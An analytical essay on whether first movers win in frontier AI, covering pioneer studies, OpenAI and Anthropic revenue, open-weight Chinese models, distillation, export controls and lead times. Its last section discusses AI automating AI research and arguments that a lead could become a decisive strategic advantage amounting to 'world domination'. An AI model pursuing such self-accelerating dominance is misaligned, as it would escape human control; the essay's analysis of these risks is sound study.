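### Counting the pioneers that died

Until the 1990s, most of the evidence suggested that pioneers had an advantage. Much of it came from PIMS, a database of companies' answers to questions about their own business units. In one study of 371 consumer-goods businesses, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent, early followers 17 per cent and late entrants 12 per cent. Researchers using another database estimated that the second brand to enter a market would get a share 71 per cent as large as the pioneer's, and the third 58 per cent.

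*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) explains why these studies were likely to overstate pioneers' success. The databases left out businesses that had failed. They also relied on firms' own accounts of their history, and 52 per cent of the businesses in PIMS classed themselves as pioneers. When a firm has dominated a market for decades, the people who work there can easily have forgotten, or never known, that another firm started it.

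Golder and Tellis used accounts written at the time, from about 450 articles and 125 books, to work out which firm first sold a product in each of 36 categories, from chewing gum to video recorders, and how it was doing in 1990. They counted a pioneer as a failure if it no longer sold the product under its original brand name. They did the same for "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

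| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | 47% | 8% |
| **Average market share** | 10% | 28% |
| **Led the market in 1990** | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. In disposable nappies, for example, Chux was on sale in 1950, and Pampers arrived in 1961.

Survivor bias, the error of studying only survivors, accounts for about half of the gap between Golder and Tellis's 10 per cent and the earlier studies' figure of about 30 per cent. The surviving pioneers had an average share of 19 per cent, and including the failures, with a share of zero, lowers the average to 10 per cent. Most of the remaining gap probably exists because the studies identified different firms as the pioneers.

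The table does not show that following is safer than pioneering. The study counted a firm as an early leader only if it had already beaten its rivals, and it did not count all the firms that entered shortly after the pioneer and disappeared. A fair comparison would include their failure rate. The study also measured market share, not profit, so some of the pioneers that failed may have made good money first.

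Studies of profit are rarer, and their results are more mixed. William Boulding and Markus Christen used PIMS data in 2003 and found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. An advantage of that length would still be worth a lot to an AI company, but survivor bias could affect this result too.

Pioneers have a harder time when technology changes quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers have lower market shares and fail more often in categories where later entrants benefit from newer technology. It also finds they do worse where customers care more about quality and better where customers want variety. When European mobile phone networks moved from 2G to 3G, the companies that had pioneered 2G lost their advantage in market share and profit.

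AI fits these conditions uncomfortably well. New models replace old ones every few months, and most customers want whichever one does the job best. Samsung is a more encouraging example for AI companies. It earned high profits at the start of each generation of memory chips, before rivals arrived, and invested them in the next, which kept it in the lead for several generations in a row.

Lieberman himself now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He has never published an empirical study of the question. He once tried to study 1990s internet companies, but gave up because he could not settle who counted as a first mover or how long an advantage had to last.

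### OpenAI's head start

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI began selling access to a large language model in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in 2022. By Golder and Tellis's definitions, Google was an inventor, and OpenAI was both the pioneer and the early leader.

It no longer has the highest revenue. The table shows revenue at a yearly rate, which companies calculate by scaling up a recent month or quarter:

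| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **End of 2024** | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| **End of 2025** | Over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| **Third quarter of 2026, times four** | $40 billion | $68 billion |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave its figures for 2024 and 2025, and InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* gives Anthropic's. CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026) gives third-quarter figures of $10 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic, and attributes part of the gap to differences in how the two account for sales through cloud companies.

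On these numbers, Anthropic had passed OpenAI by the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion. OpenAI had therefore led for about three and a half years after launching ChatGPT, compared with five years for the typical pioneer in Golder and Tellis's post-war categories.

OpenAI's sales have since stalled. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a report that they were running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below target. OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates this rate, so it may not be closely comparable with other companies' figures.

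Google is harder to place because it sells AI as part of its search engine, office software and cloud services. Forlini reports that Google's newest model, Neon, is taking market share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

Anthropic gained mainly by selling to businesses. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers in April, according to data from Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards. Ramp's clients are not a random sample of businesses, but the revenue figures are consistent with this. OpenAI is stronger with the public. In June, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quoted an analyst who said Anthropic's Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Millions of people tried ChatGPT first and never saw a reason to leave. That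 is a first-mover advantage, though so far it has presumably made OpenAI less money than the company hoped.

GitHub had been selling a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology since 2022, so Anthropic could be called a pioneer in AI coding only if the market were narrowed to agents that write software. Golder and Tellis warn against defining markets so narrowly, because every leader would then be the pioneer of something and no evidence could count against the theory that pioneers have an advantage.

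Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is earning the kind of profit that "first-mover advantage" suggests. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion last quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third.

### How easily can customers leave?

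A business that uses a model through a programming interface can sometimes switch to a rival's by changing a few lines of code, though it then has to test that everything still works. Businesses that pay by use provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The company warns in its prospectus that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

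At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue in the previous three months. It now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It is using discounts to create switching costs, which suggests that they would not be very high otherwise.

Sales also seem to follow the quality of the models. The report that Forlini relays attributes OpenAI's stall at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Anthropic's growth also fell, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Two episodes are not much evidence, and Anthropic's growth had to slow at some point, because another year at 144 per cent a quarter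 would have taken its sales to about $400 billion a quarter.

The best evidence that customers stay is how much more they spend. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was approximately 900 per cent, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even after accounting for any who left. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had estimated between 140 and 170 per cent. CFi.CN's article argues that switching becomes expensive once a business has built Claude into its daily work, which seems plausible.

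But retention would also look excellent if businesses were spending far more on every good model. It will be a better measure of loyalty when the market grows more slowly. Anthropic's five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, and customers that large have the engineers to switch and could save a lot by doing so.

Network effects look weak, because a chatbot, unlike a telephone, works just as well if nobody else has one. User data may give companies with more users a similar but smaller advantage, because it shows them where their models fail. But OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic still overtook it in revenue. Businesses are often unwilling to let a developer train models on their data, so the most valuable customers may supply the least data.

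### Prices and Chinese open-weight models

Competition is pushing prices down, but so far only modestly for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because use increased.

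Open-weight models could cut prices much further. Any cloud company with enough chips can run one, so several can offer the same model, and competition among them drives the price towards the cost of running it. A frontier developer also has to pay for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers' requests and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. A company that offers somebody else's open-weight model can avoid that development spending, which is a clear case of the free-riding that Lieberman and Montgomery described.

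Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American companies use them for ordinary commercial reasons. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that Qwen was very good, fast and cheap, and that Airbnb did not use OpenAI's latest models much in its live service because others were faster and cheaper. A company can run Qwen on American servers without sending its customers' data to China, though it cannot easily check the model for hidden flaws.

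Matt Rogers, who runs the food-recycling company Mill, told Axios that businesses switching to cheaper models was an "existential" risk for AI companies, and that some open models were just as good. Buyers who want a cheap American model are also getting more choice. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December.

"Existential" seems too strong a word, for now, for the threat from cheap models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, although cheap Chinese models were available throughout. A business can send routine messages to a cheap model and difficult programming to an expensive one, and evidently many businesses think the difficult work is worth paying for. Open-weight models are still a danger to the leaders, because each new one can do some of the work that previously needed a frontier model. The leaders can charge a high price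 only for the work these models can't do, so they have to keep improving their own models just to keep the same amount of business.

### Scarce compute, and who gets the profit

AI companies gain most clearly from moving early when they buy compute. Anthropic says in its filing that compute under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic blames the loss mainly on those short-term purchases, although it also had a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations. A rival that had signed long contracts for the same capacity a year or two earlier would have paid less.

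Both companies are now signing huge, long-term contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. According to CFi.CN, OpenAI has committed about $750 billion through 2029, or 15 years of revenue at its current rate.

These contracts are an advantage as long as compute stays scarce. If prices fall, a latecomer will be able to rent newer chips for less while the pioneers keep paying the old price. Much of the pioneers' compute bill is also fixed, while most of their customers can leave when they like, so a company that loses customers may still have to pay for compute it no longer needs.

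Capital is scarce too. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) suggested that whichever of the two companies went public first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Anthropic went first, with a record flotation in November, while OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. But investors were also choosing between a company near break-even and one with enormous losses. It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's success came from being first and how much from being the better investment, which is the difficulty Lieberman and Montgomery complained about in 1988.

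Money helps a company hire good researchers but does not keep them from leaving, and California generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. OpenAI, the pioneer, trained the people who left to found Anthropic, and they then overtook it.

Teece's theory suggests that the companies that own the chips and data centres could profit from AI models that others develop. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $390 billion with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google also designs its own AI chips and can offer AI to billions of people through its search engine and phone operating system. If the best models become interchangeable, these companies could collect most of the profit whichever model customers choose, as General Electric did with the scanner. If compute becomes plentiful and good models remain hard to make, Anthropic and OpenAI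 will have the stronger bargaining position, but they will still be bound by contracts they signed when compute was expensive.

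## How long does a lead at the frontier of AI last?

Anthropic and OpenAI can charge high prices only for work that cheaper models can't do, so their profits depend on how quickly rivals match them. In late 2026 the top American companies are weeks apart, while Chinese and open-weight models are probably four to ten months behind. That range is wide partly because the gap itself varies and partly because people measure it differently.

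### Measuring a lead in months

Lead time is how long a follower takes to match what the leader can do now. To measure it, researchers need a score and a release date for every model. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last day on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap is the time between those two days.

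For example, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 January 2026, scored 148, while OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. If a follower has to beat the leader's score, Kimi K2.5 had not yet matched GPT-5 and was almost six months behind. But the scores are uncertain by several points, so Epoch AI's main method is to count a follower as level if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of recalculations on resampled data. Kimi K2.5 would probably pass that test against GPT-5. If the first model clearly better than Kimi K2.5 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, Kimi K2.5 was only ten weeks behind.

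The measured lag also depends on the date of the measurement. A follower is closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, then falls further behind until its next release. If each new Chinese model equals the best American model of four months earlier, and one appears every six months, the lag ranges from four to ten months and averages seven.

People tend to write about the gap between American and Chinese models on the day a new model is released. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought the gap had shrunk to a couple of weeks, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment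 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly below the latest frontier models on cybersecurity tasks.

The choice of tests can change the measured lead by months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. On benchmarks CAISI had chosen before seeing the results, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

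CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

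V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but both scored above 95 per cent, which left little room for a gap. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, sometimes without meaning to, but can't easily do so for private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, similarly puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

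All these methods can miss models that a company keeps to itself. If Anthropic has a much better model than the ones it has released, the published gap understates its lead.

### Three weeks at the top

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its Intelligence Index on 27 October. First place then changed hands twice in a fortnight:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Score |
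|---|---|---|
| 27 October | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the new index | 58 |
| 28 October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon takes first place | 60 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, which takes first place | 65 |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes second | About 62 |

The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

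On 27 October Google's best model on the index, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50 points, eight fewer than Anthropic's. A day later, Gemini 4 Carbon put Google ahead. Google had been developing the new model while the public ranking showed the company well behind. Even when the model took first place, only selected users could try it, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

Google's lead lasted 12 days, and OpenAI passed Carbon's score within three weeks. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September, so Google took between one and two months to beat it. A fair estimate is that the top American companies take between a few weeks and two months to match one another's models, but this is based on a small sample from an unusually busy autumn.

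Which model leads also depends on the index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. Earlier in the year, OpenAI led Anthropic by one point on an older version of Artificial Analysis' index (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Google then took a four-point lead (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns against comparing scores across versions, because the tests change as well as the models.

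The October revision, for example, widened the gap between the best closed and open-weight models from 3 points to 12, because the new version relies more on private and harder tests. Less than three weeks earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported that the gap between the two countries was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

### How far behind are China and open-weight models?

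Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so estimates of the two gaps overlap.

Epoch AI finds, on its own index, that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. It estimates that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six if the follower has to beat the leader's score outright. Four months seems too short. The average gap in ability was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

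*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only cybersecurity. It puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The software company Mozilla estimated a gap of four months for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

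| Gap | Estimated lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Between top American companies | Weeks to two months | Rough estimate from Artificial Analysis' index, autumn 2026 |
| United States over China | 7 months on average | Epoch AI, since 2023 |
| United States over China | About 8 months | CAISI, April 2026 |
| Closed over open-weight | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 |
| Closed over open-weight, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 months | AISI, mid-2026 |

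It is hard to tell whether these gaps are shrinking. The gap AISI reports has narrowed, while Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models has grown slightly from three months, its figure for the period up to October 2025.

### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

Four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that did roughly as well. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The company published the method and the weights, and used R1's answers to train smaller models that anyone could run.

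The low training cost alarmed investors most. DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million to train the underlying model, when American companies were spending about $100 million. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, a one-day record at the time. But the $6 million covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the hardware.

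DeepSeek did not overtake the Americans afterwards. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. By then the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai had models about as good as DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek's lead within China had not lasted either. The episode is strong evidence that a follower can catch up quickly on a new method once somebody has shown that it works, though getting ahead requires finding the next method.

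### Published research, job moves and theft

A follower can save years by reading published research. Google published the transformer, for example, and every developer of large language models could use it. Researchers also take what they know to their next job. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the past year. An engineer whose contract forbids him to take documents will probably still remember which experiments failed. This movement of staff probably helps to explain why the American companies are so close together. The paper adds that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, but many of them work in America, so the figure doesn't show how much knowledge reached Chinese companies.

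Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, could close a gap much faster. But the thief would fall behind again as the owner released better models, unless he also learned how to train them. Abiri's examples don't show anyone stealing weights that a company had kept to itself. The weights of Meta's LLaMA were leaked in March 2023, but Meta had already been sharing them with researchers. A hacker who broke into OpenAI that year obtained details of its work, but Abiri gives no indication that these included the weights.

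### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends difficult questions to the stronger "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. Paying for the answers is much cheaper than discovering how to produce them.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents that looked at how developers distill US models. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

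Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

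The best test of whether distillation matters is what happens when American companies block it. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its large GLM-5.5 model, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a source cited in The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Companies miss release dates for many other reasons, though. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to Google and Meta models instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). So distillation evidently matters, but a safeguard at one company may just send developers to another.

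### Better algorithms and less compute

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer can therefore reach a given level of ability with a sixth of the compute it would have needed a year earlier. If a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute but learns every new method immediately, it will match the leader's current model after

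t = ln *k* / ln 6 years

A follower with half the leader's compute would be about five months behind, and one with a ninth about 15 months. Parrack puts America's AI compute at nine times China's, yet Chinese developers have typically been about half as far behind as this formula implies. Distillation may be one reason. Another may be that American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and the rest is split among several competitors.

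Epoch AI's estimates for individual models are even further from the formula. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. At sixfold a year, making up that difference would take about 16 months, but Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. However, the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative and may be too high.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's models have typically been too high. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, but calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

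These claims are compatible because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. They try ideas on small models, then test the ones that work on larger models. A company with nine times as many chips can try far more ideas. The sixfold yearly gain helps followers only once they learn the new methods, and until then it can extend the leader's advantage.

### Secrecy

Companies have become much less willing to share their methods. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. When OpenAI released o1, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals could see the answers but not the steps that would have been most useful for distillation.

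A company can go further and not sell the model at all. Its rivals then have no outputs to copy and may not know what is possible, while the company can still use the model for its own research. But it gives up the revenue, which is hard if it needs outside investors to pay for its chips. A rival may also release something similar anyway. Restricting a model to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is a compromise.

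### Do export controls preserve a lead?

For years Chinese developers got around American chip controls by renting chips abroad. Nvidia chips outside China were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s.

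An H100 chip can do up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 750 H100s would need over seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to repeat that of GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the computation GPT-5 required. Neither figure includes the experiments done before training.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. In the example above, where each model arrives four months behind, a 12-month interval would raise the average lag from seven months to ten. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the new rule and the crackdown on distillation as a serious threat to the whole Chinese industry.

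The case against controls is that they encourage substitutes. Chinese companies responded to earlier controls by stockpiling chips, developing their own and learning to use fewer. DW traces their preference for open, "good enough" models to the chip shortage. Four days after the new rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says performs like models three or four times its size. Abiri cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence, in research budgets or patents, that the controls hindered innovation. But those are poor measures of whether a Chinese AI developer can get enough chips.

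DeepSeek's R1 was not a fair test of American export controls, though people often cite DeepSeek as an example of their failure. R1 used H800 chips, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market and which American rules allowed Nvidia to sell there until October 2023. If DeepSeek had been unable to buy them, it would have had a much harder time.

The two arguments mostly concern different periods. Chinese companies can write more efficient software within months, but when they publish their methods, American companies can use them on more chips. Chinese chips are a more serious substitute but will take longer, since Huawei is likely to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Controls therefore look useful if the next few years are decisive, but if the benefits of AI take decades to arrive, the greater concern is that controls give China's chipmakers a protected market.

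### How durable is the American lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri disputes the argument that America should drop safety rules to go faster. He says the argument only makes sense if a temporary burst of speed can produce a lasting lead. He calls this the "durable lead assumption" and thinks the evidence refutes it. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers, fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year.

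Those figures exaggerate how far the lead has shrunk. The best models were close to the maximum score on MMLU, so the gap would have shrunk even if the weaker models hadn't really caught up. Abiri's period also ends just after R1, when the gap was unusually small. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese developers have stayed roughly seven months behind for roughly three years, eventually matching each leading American model but never taking the lead. America's lead has therefore lasted much longer than the advantage of any single American model.

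But Abiri is right about how much America would gain from a sprint. If skipping safety tests saved three months, America would be about three months further ahead, and nothing in the record suggests that those months would turn into years by themselves. Safeguards against distillation and controls on chips do seem to have slowed Chinese developers, and neither requires America to give up safety rules. The case for a sprint would be stronger if better AI sped up AI research, because three extra months might then matter far more than they do now.

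## Could a small lead grow instead of shrinking?

A three-month lead would matter far more if the leader could use it to pull further ahead. In most industries, a better product does little to help invent the next one. A better car, for example, doesn't help engineers design its successor. But AI can already do some of the research needed to improve AI. If it speeds up that research enough, a lead might widen even if the leader is no cleverer or luckier than its rivals.

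### AI that improves AI

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

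Good was writing about machines leaving people behind. A company would leave its rivals behind only if they couldn't get a similar machine soon afterwards. Good also assumed that each improvement would quickly lead to the next, but the next one might be much harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this second assumption in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) by asking what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the problems getting harder, and progress accelerates.

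Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If *r* is 2, the next takes 4.2 months and the one after that takes three. If *r* is 0.8, they take 7.1 and 8.5 months, so progress slows and the explosion ends. Eth and Davidson thought an *r* above 1 was plausible. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses scenarios from their work in which automating the research makes software progress three to six times as fast.

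### The same lag, a wider gap

Faster progress can make a lead more valuable even without an intelligence explosion. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, with many projects growing together and copying one another. They thought nobody would get far enough ahead to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination.

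Kokotajlo accepted that progress might be gradual in this sense but thought it could also be 10 to 100 times as fast. At ten times the old pace, a three-year lead equals thirty years of ordinary progress, and at a hundred times, so does a lead of under four months. Thirty years of progress took fighter aircraft from the biplanes of 1918 to the jets of 1948.

Smaller speed-ups would also widen a lead, but by less. Algorithms have been getting about six times as efficient every year, so a developer six months ahead has methods about 2.4 (√6) times as efficient as its rival's. If progress went twice as fast, six months would bring what used to be a year's gain, and the same lead would make the developer's methods six times as efficient.

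| Lead | Gap at a sixfold gain per year | At twice that pace | At four times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.4-fold | 6-fold | 36-fold |
| 12 months | 6-fold | 36-fold | 1,296-fold |

The top American AI companies are about a month apart, and a lead that short would stay small even if progress became four times faster. America's lead over China has averaged seven months, so faster progress could make it much more valuable.

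However, the follower may not stay the same number of months behind. It will if its lag depends on calendar time, for example because it has to wait for the leader to release a model before distilling it. But if followers are behind because they have to do the research themselves, faster research helps them too. A rival that was six months behind would do the same research in three, and the gap would stay at 2.4-fold. Kokotajlo later decided that a key step in his argument was flawed, and accepted that a speed-up spread over many projects makes it much harder for any one of them to get decisively ahead.

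The leader gains most if it alone speeds up. If it starts six months ahead and doubles its pace while the follower's pace stays the same, the gap grows from 2.4-fold to almost 15-fold in a year. The follower would need another 18 months at its old pace to reach the level the leader has reached by then.

### Has the speed-up begun?

A small lead could probably grow, at least at Anthropic. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

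Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's analysis of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

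METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Progress can also accelerate for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models, a new method that people invented. According to METR, AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

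Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This makes METR's conclusions harder to check. The removal is also slight evidence about leads, because Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its rivals don't.

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The threshold is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and Anthropic counts expected as well as observed progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's figures show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

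But even if Anthropic is speeding up, its lead isn't necessarily growing. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Rivals have also kept up with Anthropic's released models. On Artificial Analysis' index, Google briefly overtook Anthropic a year after the acceleration began, and OpenAI came close soon after. Either the other companies have sped up too, or they are copying fast enough to compensate. Anthropic may be further ahead with its unreleased models, but its rivals have unreleased models as well.

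### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast.

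Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of research grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a fast pace is hard to sustain. Cotra roughly estimates ten times the labour, though it could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12 times.

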